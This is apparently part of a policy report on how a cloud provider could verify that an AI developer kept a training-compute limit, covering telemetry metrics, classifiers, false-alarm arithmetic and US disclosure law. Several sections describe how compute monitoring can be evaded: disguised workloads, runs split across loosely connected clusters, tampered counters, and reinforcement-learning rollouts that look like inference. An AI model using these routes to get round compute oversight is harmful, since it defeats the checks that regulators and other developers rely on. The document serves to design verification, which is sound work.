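"Utilisation" means different things in different manuals. For TPUs, Google Cloud's *Monitor Cloud TPU VMs* defines it as the operations performed in a period divided by the most the chip could have performed, which is very nearly what P needs. AWS's measure for Nvidia GPUs is the percentage of time that at least one program was running on the chip, so a GPU can score 100% while doing a small fraction of the operations it's capable of.

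A's chips might be busy 95% of the time but average only 35% of their peak speed. If P multiplied the busy time by the peak speed, it would get 7.3×10²⁶ FLOP and could not confirm that A had kept its promise, even if A had. Busy time still gives P a valid upper limit, because an idle chip computes nothing. If A's chips were busy for less than 65% of the quarter, that alone would show that A had kept its promise. But a developer that pays for 100,000 chips will try to keep them busier than that.

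Nvidia's chips have performance counters, which count events such as the instructions a chip has carried out. These counts are closer to what P needs. Heim and colleagues note that a provider may need the chip maker's own tools to read them. They add that collecting such detailed telemetry on an individual customer would be unusual, and that the provider would have to make its policy clear in the terms of service.

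If P can't read the counters, it can estimate computation from power. A chip draws much more power when it is working than when it is idle, but power doesn't rise in proportion to the work done, so P would have to calibrate the estimate for each type of chip. P could also use the rate at which data moves in and out of a chip's memory. Each of these measures is weak alone, and Heim and colleagues recommend combining them. For example, if the counters showed light use while the chips were drawing close to their maximum power, P would have reason to distrust the counters.

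Google's TPUs are the most promising case because Google automatically collects the right measure. Anthropic rents these chips, so the case is real. However, Google Cloud's *Stop Training Blind* describes a newer TPU telemetry program that runs in the customer's part of the machine. The program reads TensorCore utilisation (use of the chip's main computing unit) directly from the hardware, but B would still want to know whether the customer could alter the figures before Google received them.

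In a footnote, Heim and colleagues say that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation to reach the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in the 2023 US executive order. At a peak of 989×10¹² FLOP/s per chip, that cluster would do about 1.6×10²⁶ FLOP, and about 38,000 chips would be enough. The footnote doesn't state a peak speed, but its figures would fit a chip with a peak of about 630×10¹² FLOP/s.

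This doesn't undermine their method, but anyone who used the 60,000 figure to decide which customers to watch would miss a customer with 45,000 H100s, which could still cross the threshold within the quarter.

### Lower-precision arithmetic raises the ceiling

The 989×10¹² figure is for 16-bit numbers. An H100 can work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise. If A used 8-bit arithmetic throughout, its ceiling would be about 1.5×10²⁷ FLOP, three times the limit, so A would reach the limit at an average utilisation of about 33%.

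P can't assume that A used only 16-bit precision. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* reports that developers have already trained large language models at low precision, citing Inflection AI's use of an 8-bit format in 2023. Newer chips can also do 4-bit arithmetic, which is even faster.

A percentage can therefore mislead B. An average of 35% means 2.7×10²⁶ FLOP at 16 bits, which clears A, but 5.4×10²⁶ at 8 bits, which doesn't. P would have to report the number of operations or say which precision the percentage refers to. Real training mixes precisions, because some steps need more exact numbers than others, so the true ceiling would lie somewhere between the two. Some performance counters record operations separately by precision, which would remove the ambiguity if P could read them. Without them, P has to use the 8-bit ceiling to be safe, and it will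 clear fewer honest customers.

The agreement could instead count an 8-bit operation as half an operation. The ceiling would drop back to 7.7×10²⁶, but only because the unit had changed. If 8-bit training works nearly as well per operation as 16-bit training, A could then do almost twice as much useful training under the same limit. Developers would have to agree on how to weight 8-bit operations before they asked P to count them.

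### What the type of service hides

P sees most when it runs the software between A and the hardware. In an ordinary cloud, this is the hypervisor, which creates and manages virtual machines, and Heim and colleagues point out that a provider may be able to take measurements from it. Managed services, in which the provider also runs some of the software that organises the customer's jobs, can make more data available. Google sets up detailed GPU monitoring in advance for customers of its managed service. AWS's *Amazon ECS Managed Instances now supports NVIDIA GPU metrics* (2026) announced measurements of GPU use, memory and health for one of AWS's managed services, though the customer has to switch them on.

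**Bare-metal rental** removes the hypervisor, and Heim and colleagues consider chip utilisation and performance counters difficult to collect without one. P may still see more than power and network traffic, depending on how it built its machines. abhijithmp and Ketkar say that their guidance on virtual machines also applies to bare-metal machines with supported GPUs, which suggests that Google could still collect power and busy time there. But P would probably lose the count of operations, which is the measurement most likely to clear A.

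Encryption hides the contents of A's data. AWS goes further and says that with Nitro, which runs its virtual machines, it has no way for any person or system to log in to the underlying machines, read a customer's memory or open the customer's encrypted storage. Staff who maintain a machine can use only a limited set of logged commands, none of which gives access to customer data. When engineers can't diagnose a fault this way, they have to ask the customer to help reproduce it on separate hardware.

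This is AWS's description of its own system. If it is right, Amazon couldn't inspect Anthropic's code on those machines even if B demanded it. But encryption does little to compute accounting. It doesn't change how many chips A rented, how much power they drew or how many bytes passed between them, and P can still see which machines exchanged data and when. (A later section takes up trusted execution environments.)

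With **a customer-run scheduler**, the provider can't see the list of jobs. Suppose A's own scheduler records one training run on 60,000 chips and several hundred experiments on the other 40,000. P sees 100,000 busy chips but can't tell which chips belong to which job. A could give P its scheduler logs, and P could check them against its own figures for power and traffic. If the logs showed 60,000 chips in use during a week when 90,000 were drawing full power, P would know something was wrong. If the numbers agreed, P would still be relying on A's word for what each job was.

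### The same total, used three ways

A total can clear A only if it is below the limit. Suppose that A used 8-bit arithmetic and P's counters show 6×10²⁶ FLOP for the quarter, about 39% of the 8-bit peak. A could have spent it in any of these ways:

- A trained one model on the whole cluster for 90 days, using 6×10²⁶ FLOP and breaking its promise.
- A ran 40 experiments of 1.5×10²⁵ FLOP each. None came close to the limit.
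- A trained nothing and used the chips to answer users' questions with models it already had.

P's count of operations is correct in all three cases, so better counters wouldn't help. P needs a way to divide the total among jobs.

P can do part of this from network records, without learning what the jobs were. Chips working on the same job must exchange data, so P can use the traffic between them to sort A's cluster into groups. If the 100,000 chips worked all quarter as ten separate groups of 10,000, no group could have done more than about 1.5×10²⁶ FLOP, even at the 8-bit peak. That would clear A whether the groups were training models or serving users. Sometimes P wouldn't need to look at the traffic. Heim and colleagues observe that a provider can tell from its network's layout whether two nodes can communicate at all, and nodes that can't communicate can't share a job.

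P can also use its counts of operations to work out how much computation each group did. If 60,000 of the chips formed one group and did 3.6×10²⁶ FLOP, and the other 40,000 formed a second group and did the remaining 2.4×10²⁶, neither group reached the limit, although the cluster as a whole exceeded it.

This works only if the groups are separate. The training methods described earlier, in which clusters exchange updates only occasionally, would let A spread one run over several groups with little traffic between them. P would need a rule for how much traffic makes two groups count as one. Groups can also change during the quarter. A might train a model on the whole cluster for six weeks, save it, and then continue training it on half the chips. P would see a large group followed by a smaller one, and to be safe it would have to add their operations together, because A could have continued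 the same run on the smaller group.

If the traffic shows that nearly all of A's chips were working together, P can't clear A by dividing the chips into groups. P then has to judge from the pattern of activity whether the work was training. Heim and colleagues expect a chip's utilisation to stay fairly constant during training and to vary when it serves users.

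## How well can telemetry tell training from other work?

A large training run repeats the same short cycle many thousands of times. Each chip runs a batch of data through the model (the forward pass), then works back through it to calculate how the model's internal numbers should change (the backward pass). The chips exchange these proposed changes, called gradients, and update their copies of the model together. No chip can start the next cycle until the slowest one has finished.

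Chips draw more power while they calculate than while they exchange gradients, so the whole cluster's power use rises and falls as training alternates between the two. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* (2025) shows this as a square wave in measurements from eight machines training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, use a model in which power falls by about 30% roughly once a second. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that a large cluster's power use may fall by 80–95% in a fraction of a second, every few seconds. Averaged over a few minutes, either pattern would look like steady, heavy use.

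Network traffic follows the same cycle. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) explains that chips holding different layers of a model pass small, equal-sized messages along a chain throughout the cycle. Chips holding copies of the same layers exchange gradients in a much larger burst at the end.

A model serving users doesn't show this regular cycle, because requests arrive at different times and vary in length, and the serving software adds and removes them at every step. But Kimpson and colleagues point out that bulk inference jobs, such as testing a model on a long list of questions, may have a cycle like training's, and so may a group of servers that only process incoming prompts.

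P can't tell training from other work by averages alone. Rahman and Tajdari's *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* compared training with 286 non-training configurations on an H100 by how much arithmetic each did per byte moved from memory. About a third of the non-training configurations (101) fell within the range for training. Training on a page of text takes roughly three times the energy of running the model over it, because the backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. But P can't apply that ratio directly, because it doesn't know how many pages A processed. P has to look at how the readings change over time.

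### Learning the pattern from labelled runs

P could write simple rules by hand, such as flagging any job that keeps more than 10,000 chips under heavy load for a week. It could also train a classifier, a program that learns to sort jobs into categories. P would run jobs of known types, record their telemetry and label each recording with the job's type. The classifier would learn to distinguish the types by combinations of features such as average power, how much the power varies and whether its pattern repeats. P would then test the classifier on runs it had not seen.

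Heim and colleagues recommend doing this for each kind of large cluster a provider sells. Customers would also declare the purpose of their biggest jobs. The provider would check each declaration against the classifier's result and investigate when that result was inconclusive.

Their case for feasibility rested partly on classifying jobs from a university supercomputer. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) published recordings of 3,430 labelled jobs run on its Nvidia V100 GPUs. Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, then built classifiers that labelled more than 95% of the test recordings correctly by summarising each whole recording instead of looking at one short stretch.

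This result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because every labelled job was a training job. The classifiers were tested on identifying which kind of neural network a job was training, not on separating training from inference. A job that used several GPUs also produced several recordings, and Weiss and colleagues appear to have split the recordings at random between training and test sets. If so, a classifier may have been trained on one GPU's recording and tested on another from the same job, which would make the test easier.

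Heim and colleagues gave three cautions. The researchers had run most of the labelled jobs themselves, probably with more uniform software and data than real customers use. They had covered few types and sizes of hardware. A 5% error rate may also be too high if each false alarm means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

### 1,404 runs on nine GPU models

Rahman and Tajdari tested whether telemetry can distinguish training from other work, as P requires. They read nine counters built into Nvidia's GPUs once a second. The counters measure how busy the chip and its memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data flowing in and out over the link to the rest of the computer. None exposes the customer's code, data or model.

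The tests covered 1,404 runs of 162 workloads (the paper's table adds up to only 149) on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. The classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of 400 decision trees. It classified 30 seconds of readings at a time, and the researchers always tested it on runs kept out of its training data.

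The classifier labelled 98.2% of these 30-second windows correctly. It identified 98.9% of the training windows and mislabelled 3.06% of the others as training. Shortening the windows to five seconds made almost no difference. When trained on eight GPU models and tested on a ninth, the classifier was at least 99% accurate on undisguised work. Accuracy fell to 43–87% on the hardest disguised workloads when the classifier's training data did not include that kind of disguise.

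Each test used a single machine with at most eight GPUs, whereas A's 100,000 chips would fill 12,500 such machines. Rahman and Tajdari expect large training runs to remain distinctive because they need so much communication. That seems likely, but their experiments don't test it.

The runs also leave out much of what a frontier developer does, including serving many users at once, which is the most obvious innocent explanation for a busy cluster. All the chips were Nvidia's, so the results may not carry over to the Trainium chips and TPUs that Anthropic rents. And the researchers assumed that nobody had tampered with the counters, which P can't assume if it reads them through an operating system that A controls.

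### Evidence from larger clusters

The closest thing to a production-scale test comes from Huawei's cloud division. Engineers there wanted to learn why customers' training jobs were slow, without asking for the customers' code or settings. Jiang and colleagues built a system that uses the network switches' records of which chips exchanged data, when, and how much.

The system first puts any two chips that exchange data into the same group. Chips inside one machine can communicate without using the switches, so the system then merges groups that occupy exactly the same machines. On a cluster of 2,880 GPUs, it found 19 separate jobs from one minute of records, and the engineers checked the result with the teams running them. For five jobs of 1,024 GPUs each, the system also correctly identified which chips were exchanging gradients and which were passing data between layers.

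This supports the earlier idea of dividing A's cluster into groups of machines by traffic, but it doesn't show that P can tell training from inference. The platform existed to run training, so the engineers already knew what kind of jobs to look for. Serving a very large model to users also takes several machines, and those would form a group too.

Kimpson and colleagues had to simulate the power readings for whole data centres, and they note that real measurements at that scale are proprietary. The hyperscalers are well placed to test classifiers on real measurements. Google, for example, could test one on Gemini's training and on its own chatbot service, since it knows which is which. B would then have to decide whether to trust Google's account of the results.

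### Thirty false alarms for five forbidden runs

Even a classifier that is right 98% of the time can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that providers check 1,000 large allocations of chips. Five contain a forbidden training run, and the other 995 contain no training at all. If the classifier judges each allocation once, at the rates that Rahman and Tajdari measured, the results are:

- 98.9% of 5 forbidden runs gives about 5 true alarms.
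- 3.06% of 995 innocent allocations gives about 30 false alarms.

Only about one alarm in seven flags a forbidden run. Forbidden runs are so rare that even a small error rate on permitted allocations produces more false alarms than correct ones.

The measured rates are for 30-second windows, though, and a 90-day quarter contains 259,200 of them. P shouldn't raise an alarm whenever a single window looks like training, because at a 3.06% error rate an innocent allocation would have nearly 8,000 such windows in the quarter. If P instead checked two windows and required both to look like training, and the errors were independent, the expected number of false alarms would fall from 30 to about one, and P would still catch nearly all five forbidden runs.

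The errors may well not be independent. A false-positive rate of 3.06% could mean that every innocent job looks like training about 3% of the time, in which case repeated observation would clear those jobs. It could also mean that about 3% of innocent jobs always look like training, perhaps because they process data in a regular cycle. P would then get the same 30 false alarms however long it watched.

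A missed run can stay undetected for the same reason. Kimpson and colleagues simulated 200 disguised runs, each lasting a day, and kept each run's underlying rhythm and background fixed. Their test caught 87% of the runs when it combined all the day's readings. For 25 runs, however, the evidence did not build up on average, so the test would not have caught them however long the monitoring lasted.

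P could also follow up each alarm. Asking 35 customers for an explanation is manageable, and P could compare a customer's job logs with the network records. Before making these checks, P would be rash to tell B that any of these customers had cheated.

P also has to choose the probability above which the classifier counts a window as training. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator to accept more false alarms in order to miss less training, and a cloud company to prefer fewer so that it doesn't accuse legitimate customers. B would want the regulator's cut-off, and it can't interpret "we found no training" unless it knows which cut-off P used.

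### When some training is allowed

The 995 innocent allocations in the example did no training, but A is allowed to train as long as each run stays under the limit. A will train on its cluster whether or not it cheats, so B would learn nothing new from an alarm that only detects training.

P can use the classifier to measure how much of A's computing went to work other than training. With the 16-bit ceiling of 7.7×10²⁶ FLOP, P can rule out a forbidden run by showing that at least 35% of the chip-hours, or about 76 million, went to such work.

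The classifier's ordinary errors matter much less here. If A trained on every chip all quarter, the classifier would label only about 1% of the time as other work, far short of 35%. If A spent 60% of the time training and 40% serving users, the classifier would label about 39% as other work, and P could clear A. This assumes that the error rates hold on a large cluster and that A isn't disguising anything.

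### Training that looks like inference

Reinforcement learning is hard to identify as training even when a developer disguises nothing. In this stage of training, the model attempts problems such as mathematical proofs or programming tasks, the attempts are scored, and the model is adjusted to make successful ones more likely. The part in which the model writes its attempts, called the rollout, is inference. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) notes that rollouts use the same software that serves models to the public.

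Rollouts take up much of the work:

- *History Rhymes* (2025) found that they took 84% of reinforcement-learning time for a coding model and 91% for a mathematics model, when answers could be up to 16,000 tokens (pieces of words) long. With a maximum of 32,000 or more, the share exceeded 95%.
- *SortedRL* (2026) puts them at up to 70% of computing resources with a 16,000-token maximum, and expects the share to grow as models take on longer tasks.
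- *BatchGen* (2026) gives 60–80% of training time.
- The survey of rollout efficiency measured 49% and 58% in its own smaller tests.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model, describes reinforcement learning on a 32-billion-parameter model using 28 machines. Eight of them updated the model and the other 20 generated text. A provider's classifier that judged each machine separately would probably label those 20 as inference, even though they were part of the training run.

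These are shares of reinforcement learning only, and they don't show how much of it a frontier developer does. Heim and colleagues in 2024 treated reinforcement learning as a way of refining a finished model with a smaller dataset. If it were still a small part of training, P could almost ignore it. But suppose A splits its chip-hours evenly between pre-training and reinforcement learning for the same model, and rollouts take 70% of the reinforcement learning half. Then 35% of A's chip-hours look like inference, which is about the share P needs to clear A, even though every chip was training one model for the whole quarter.

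Rollouts differ from ordinary serving in ways that P might detect. Developers often generate a fixed batch of answers and wait for the longest before updating the model, so chips go idle one after another and then all start again. *History Rhymes* reports that the first GPU to finish sat idle for about 76% of the rollout. *SortedRL* reports that one rollout typically takes 15 to 20 minutes for a 32-billion-parameter model. A classifier that uses 30-second windows can't detect a cycle that long, so P would need to combine readings over hours. The pattern is also weaker when developers overlap generation with updating to keep the chips busy, as the Olmo 3 team did.

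P could also look at network traffic. In reinforcement learning, the machines that generate text need regular copies of the updated model, and they may have little contact with outside users. But a developer also has innocent reasons to run a model without outside users, such as testing it or letting staff use it to write code. The breakdown of Rahman and Tajdari's 867 training runs lists no reinforcement learning, so their results don't show how well a classifier could tell it from these other uses.

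Better telemetry might still not distinguish training from other work, because the same generated text can be an answer for a user or training data. Which it is depends on what A does with the text afterwards, possibly weeks later and on another provider's machines. An agreement could avoid the question by treating all inference as training unless it served outside customers, but that rule would be hard on honest developers. By Downing's estimate, at most 27% of Anthropic's computing spending went on serving customers. If A divided its chip-hours the same way, P could not reach the 35% it needs, even if A had kept its promise.

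## May a provider disclose what it knows about a customer?

P's invoices, power readings and network records might be enough to clear A, but P must also be free to show B those records or a conclusion drawn from them. P almost certainly can if A gives written permission. Otherwise, the answer depends on the kind of information, who receives it and the contract between A and P. US law protects A's code and data fairly well, but offers rather weak protection for information about how many chip-hours A used.

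### What the standard contracts cover

Cloud companies publish standard terms for customers that don't negotiate their own. A provider holds roughly three kinds of information about a customer. Customer content is what the customer uploads or produces, such as code, training data and finished models. Account details are names, addresses and payment information. Usage data is what the provider's equipment records while the customer works, and P would rely mostly on it to vouch for A.

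In its customer agreement, AWS (2026) promises to look at a customer's content only as needed to run the service or obey the law, and to give it to a government or third party only when the law or a binding order requires it. Content includes the "computational results" that a customer derives, so it would cover a model that A trained. In its *Data Privacy FAQs*, AWS adds that it will try to redirect a government's demand to the customer, object to overbroad orders and notify the customer.

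Account details get less protection. AWS's *Privacy Notice* (2026) allows AWS to share personal information with other businesses that Amazon controls. AWS may also release this information outside Amazon when it believes this is appropriate to comply with the law, enforce its agreements, or protect itself, its customers or others.

Chip-hours and power readings don't fit well into either category. A didn't upload them, so they aren't content. A also didn't supply them when it opened its account, although the invoices overlap with billing information. The confidentiality clause stops the customer from disclosing AWS's secrets but places no matching duty on AWS. Under the published wording, Amazon could apparently tell B how many chips A had used without breaking an express promise. A might still argue that the law implies a duty of confidence.

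Whether a reading counts as content could also depend on who collected it. If A runs a monitoring program that sends GPU measurements to AWS for storage, A has transferred that data, and it plausibly counts as content. If Amazon measures the same chips from outside A's operating system, those measurements probably don't.

Google Cloud's "Service Data" category covers settings, usage details and performance metrics. But Google defines Service Data as personal information, so the category fits a log of who started a job better than a record of how much power 100,000 chips used. Google may share Service Data outside the company with consent, to meet legal demands, to enforce agreements, or to protect people and property.

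A general confidentiality clause could protect the rest. Google Cloud's (2019) terms for US government customers protected both sides' confidential information. Each side had to make reasonable efforts to notify the other before disclosing its information under legal process, and had to comply with the other's reasonable requests to oppose disclosure. A clause like that would help A if its usage figures counted as A's information rather than Google's.

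*Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a legal study of reporting rules for cloud companies, describes Microsoft's default ban on staff access to customer data and its policy of answering only valid legal demands. Microsoft also states that it doesn't build backdoors or give governments its encryption keys.

| | AWS | Google Cloud | Microsoft, as Lu describes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer content | No disclosure unless the law or a binding order requires it | Separate data-processing terms apply, which Lu finds less explicit about access | No staff access by default; disclosure only through valid legal process |
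| Account details | Sharing within Amazon; release outside for legal, enforcement or protective reasons | Sharing outside Google with consent, or for legal, enforcement or protective reasons | Counted as "non-content" data, along with payment details |
| Usage data | No category of its own | Same rules as account details if it is personal information | No specific rule described |
| Internal use | Content only to run the service or obey the law; personal information also to improve and develop services | Service Data also to improve services and for internal business analysis | No specific rule described |

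Neither AWS nor Google mentions its own AI laboratory in these documents. Google may combine Service Data with information from its other products, but it limits access to staff who need the data for their work. The AWS agreement lets both parties develop competing products.

**How long P keeps the data** also limits what B can check. Google Cloud keeps most types of Service Data for up to 180 days and payment records typically for at least five years. If P did the same, its readings from the first day of a quarter could be gone 90 days after the quarter ended. Years later, B could still check how many chips A had paid for, but not how heavily A had used them.

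Several other standard terms would complicate a reporting scheme. AWS forbids customers to make public statements about their use of its services, so on these terms A couldn't publish its own chip-hours. AWS can change the agreement by posting a new version. It supplies information "as is", and most of the agreement gives outsiders such as B no rights. If B brought a claim over A's use of the service and subpoenaed AWS's records, A would have to pay AWS's costs.

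Frontier developers almost certainly don't buy on these standard terms. They negotiate contracts worth billions of dollars, and most of the text is unpublished. Securities filings sometimes reveal part of it. SpaceX's did so for its agreements with Anthropic, and an older AWS customer agreement became public as an exhibit to a filing. The standard terms show where a negotiation might start, but we can't tell from them whether Amazon may currently disclose Anthropic's chip-hours.

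### The Stored Communications Act

The main US law on voluntary disclosure by cloud companies is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. One section, 18 U.S.C. § 2702, applies to companies that offer storage or computer processing to the public over a network. It distinguishes the contents of customers' communications from records about the customers.

A provider may not knowingly disclose contents to anyone unless an exception applies, such as the customer's consent. It also may not give records to a US federal, state or local government without an exception, but it may give them to "any person other than a governmental entity". If A's usage data counts as records, the Act lets P show it to A's competitors but not, without an exception, to the Department of Commerce.

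The Act doesn't override contracts, so P's contract with A could still require secrecy. The Act also doesn't require P to tell B anything. The ban probably wouldn't cover an international verification body either, because the definition of a governmental entity includes only American authorities.

Whether the Act covers cluster telemetry seems to be untested. Under the Act, "contents" means information about the substance or meaning of a communication. The model updates that two machines exchange would probably count as contents, but the number of bytes exchanged normally would not. A total of chip-hours is safely a record. Telemetry becomes harder to classify as P learns to infer more from it. Huawei's engineers worked out from traffic alone which chips held copies of the same layers, and A could argue that a reconstruction of its model's design reveals the substance of its communications.

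There is also some doubt about whether Amazon provides the New Carlisle site to "the public". AWS plainly offers its ordinary cloud to the public, but Amazon reserves this site for Anthropic under a negotiated contract. A court could treat the contract as one more sale by a public cloud company or as a private arrangement. If it were private, § 2702 wouldn't apply, and A would have to rely on its contract and other laws even for content.

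### Trade secrets, personal data and share prices

The size of A's cluster, its training schedule and how efficiently it uses its chips are valuable to A because rivals don't know them. US trade-secret law protects such information if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. P violates that law if it discloses a secret it had a duty to keep.

However, P measured these figures itself and could claim that they were never A's secret. A would have a much stronger case if its contract named usage data as A's confidential information. If A had signed terms like AWS's, which don't promise to keep such data secret, P could also argue that A hadn't taken reasonable steps to protect it.

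The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act protects individuals who tell an official or a lawyer, in confidence, about a suspected violation of law. It wouldn't protect an engineer at P who told B that A had broken a voluntary promise.

EU data-protection law applies to information about identifiable people. It covers a log showing which employee launched a job from which internet address, but not a quarterly total of chip-hours. P would need a legal basis for passing on employees' details, and A can't simply consent for its staff. Leaving out the names and addresses would be easier, since B doesn't need them.

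Securities law matters because Anthropic has filed for a stock-market listing. News that a developer had paused its training, or had broken a promise to pause, could move its share price. If P told B privately, B's staff could trade on the news before other investors heard it, which might break insider-trading law. US rules also restrict what a company may say publicly around the time of a share offering, so A's lawyers would want to check any statement that P published with A's approval.

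Once a company is listed, Regulation FD generally stops it from giving important unpublished facts to selected investors unless they agree to keep the information confidential. A rival isn't usually an investor, but Google has a stake in Anthropic. If Google were the relying developer, it would have to agree to keep Anthropic's figures confidential before receiving them.

### Microsoft's review of the Israeli military's Azure use

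Microsoft showed in 2025 how much a provider can establish about a customer without opening its files. In August, the *Guardian*, *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit had stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft, whose terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians, hired the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical consultants, to investigate.

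Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote in a message to staff published on 25 September that the company had reviewed its own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. It had not opened the Israeli defence ministry's content, because of its privacy commitments to customers. The records supported parts of the reporting and included evidence about the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft then disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions.

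Smith's message gave the conclusion and the kinds of evidence behind it, but not the amount of storage, the records themselves or the investigators' full report. He wrote that Microsoft had told the ministry about its decision, but he didn't say that the ministry had agreed to publication.

This is moderately encouraging for B. Microsoft used ordinary business records to test a claim about a powerful customer, and it published an unfavourable finding. But storage records couldn't show what the stored files contained, just as P's chip-hours can't show which model A trained. Microsoft also needed journalists with outside sources to tell it where to look.

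An earlier Microsoft review, in May 2025, found no evidence that the company's technology had been used to target or harm people in Gaza, but Microsoft acknowledged that it couldn't see what customers did on their own servers. The May and September findings concerned different questions and don't strictly conflict, but anyone who read the May statement as clearing the ministry's use of Azure in general would have been wrong. If P tells B that it "found no evidence" of a breach, B needs to know exactly what P looked for.

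### Consent, contract or legal duty

**Customer consent** is the quickest route. A writes to P and asks it to confirm certain facts to B. This removes most of the difficulties with the Stored Communications Act and trade-secret law, but it gives A too much control. A could consent after the quarters in which it kept its promise and refuse after the others. B would find a refusal suspicious, but A could blame it on its lawyers or an upcoming share sale.

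**A contract clause agreed before the quarter begins** prevents this. In it, A authorises P to report whatever P finds, and P promises to do so. B must either sign the contract or have an express right to enforce it. The clause must also survive a change of supplier, because otherwise A could end the reports by ending the contract. The weakness is that A, P and B must all agree to the clause, and any of them can refuse to renew it.

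**A legal duty** would bind unwilling companies too. The United States came closest to one with President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. It required companies to report large training runs, as well as the location and computing power of any cluster above 10²⁰ operations per second. A's 100,000 H100s have a combined peak of 9.9×10¹⁹ at 16 bits, just below the threshold, and about 2×10²⁰ at 8 bits.

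The order's reporting duty for cloud companies was narrower. They had to tell the government when foreign customers trained large models that could help with malicious cyber activity. On 29 January 2024, the Department of Commerce proposed a rule to implement this duty and a 2021 order by President Trump on identifying foreign cloud customers. According to Lu, a provider would have reported that the training run existed, along with the customer's name, address, payment source, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses.

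The proposed rule depended partly on whether a model could, for example, help carry out social-engineering or denial-of-service attacks. Lu points out that the rule left unclear how anyone would determine this. P would have struggled to judge A's unfinished model from outside.

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports. He didn't revoke his own 2021 order, so the customer-identification part of the rule still had some legal basis. In autumn 2025, Lu still treated the rule as a draft.

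Later bills have dealt mainly with export controls. The House of Representatives passed versions of the Remote Access Security Act in September 2024 and January 2026. The Act would let the government control foreigners' remote use of restricted chips, as it already controls shipments of the chips. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have come closer to covering A and P. It would have required operators of large clusters to identify customers who rented enough computing to train a covered model, and to keep records about them.

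B would not have received a report under any of these measures. Commerce's proposed rule covered foreign customers, and Anthropic and OpenAI are American. The information would also have gone to the government, not to B.

A general duty to report on American customers might also conflict with the Stored Communications Act. The Act lists the legal processes the government can use to obtain records, such as subpoenas and court orders, and a standing duty to report every quarter isn't obviously one of them. Congress could write an exception, or a regulator could require A to consent to P's reports as a condition of some licence or public contract.

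### Constitutional limits on a reporting duty

Lu argues that a US reporting law could cover basic computing figures but would raise constitutional problems if it covered customers' code or data. Lu bases this argument on two amendments.

The Fourth Amendment restricts unreasonable searches by the government. A private company can become the government's agent if it searches mainly on the government's behalf. US law requires companies to report images of child abuse they find, but doesn't require them to search for such images. For that reason, courts have generally held that a company that chooses to scan for them isn't a government agent. Lu reasons that a duty to report training runs a provider already knows about would be similarly safe, but that a duty to search for such runs would be riskier.

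A must also have a reasonable expectation of privacy in the information. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that people have no such expectation in the telephone numbers they dial, because they give them to the phone company. Lu thinks chip-hours and usage logs would fall under the same rule. Encrypted training data probably wouldn't, because the customer has deliberately prevented the provider from reading it. Courts haven't settled this, and the legal scholar Orin Kerr has argued that encryption can't create an expectation of privacy, because it resembles translating a text into another language.

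Some of P's most useful evidence, such as detailed performance counters, falls between Lu's categories of usage figures and content. The phone company in *Smith* recorded phone numbers for its own business. P likewise has an ordinary reason to record chip-hours, but according to Heim and colleagues, collecting detailed performance counters on one customer would be unusual. If a law made P collect those counters, P would look more like a government agent, and A could more easily argue that it had never agreed to share them.

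The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people and companies speak. Courts are lenient toward laws that make businesses disclose facts that are undisputed and easy to report. Lu expects a duty to report names, payment details and computing use to pass this test. A duty to judge whether a model could be dangerous might not pass, because the provider would be giving an opinion.

Lu treats a statement that a training run took place at a certain time, using a certain amount of computing, as factual. That holds if A declared the run or P knows about it directly. If P inferred the run from telemetry, using a classifier that wrongly labels about 3% of other work as training, the statement is closer to an expert judgement. A law could probably require P to report the readings and the error rate, and let someone else draw the conclusion.

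Lu's most ambitious argument is that forcing a provider to write software that unlocks customers' encrypted data would make it express a view on privacy that it rejects. Some courts have treated encryption code as speech, but others distinguish code that expresses ideas from code that only performs a function. A court might well put a decryption tool in the second category. Apple raised a similar objection in 2016 to unlocking an iPhone for the FBI, but the FBI got into the phone another way before the courts could settle the question.

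These objections apply only when the government compels the search or the speech. If A permits P to report and P agrees to do so, neither amendment prevents it. Neither would prevent P from disclosing A's usage without A's permission if the government were not involved, but A might then have a claim under its contract.

### What A would have to sign

A permission broad enough to be useful to B, but narrow enough for A to accept, might read as follows. The figures are suggestions.

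1. After each 90-day quarter, P will report how many chips of each type A had, for how many hours, and the most that they could have computed.
2. P will report how many operations the chips performed, at which precision, and how many chip-hours have no readings. If P estimates what share of the work was not training, it will give its method and error rates.
3. P will not disclose A's code, data, models or prices, or the names of A's staff and customers.
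4. P will send these details to a reviewer that A and B have both accepted. The reviewer will tell B only whether P's records show that A stayed within the limit, show that it didn't, or can't settle the question.
5. A may read P's report five working days before P sends it and may attach an objection. A may not block or delay it, even if it is unfavourable.
6. A may withdraw this permission only for quarters that haven't begun. P will tell B within two working days if A does so, or if the contract between A and P ends.
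7. P will keep the underlying records for three years, whether or not A remains a customer.
8. P will use records that it collects only for these reports for no other purpose, and will not show them to its own AI laboratory.
9. Everyone who receives unpublished information under this permission will keep it confidential and will not trade on it.
10. This permission does not extend to governments. If a government demands the records, P will tell A unless the law forbids it.
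11. These terms override P's standard terms. P and A may not change them without B's agreement, and B may enforce them.

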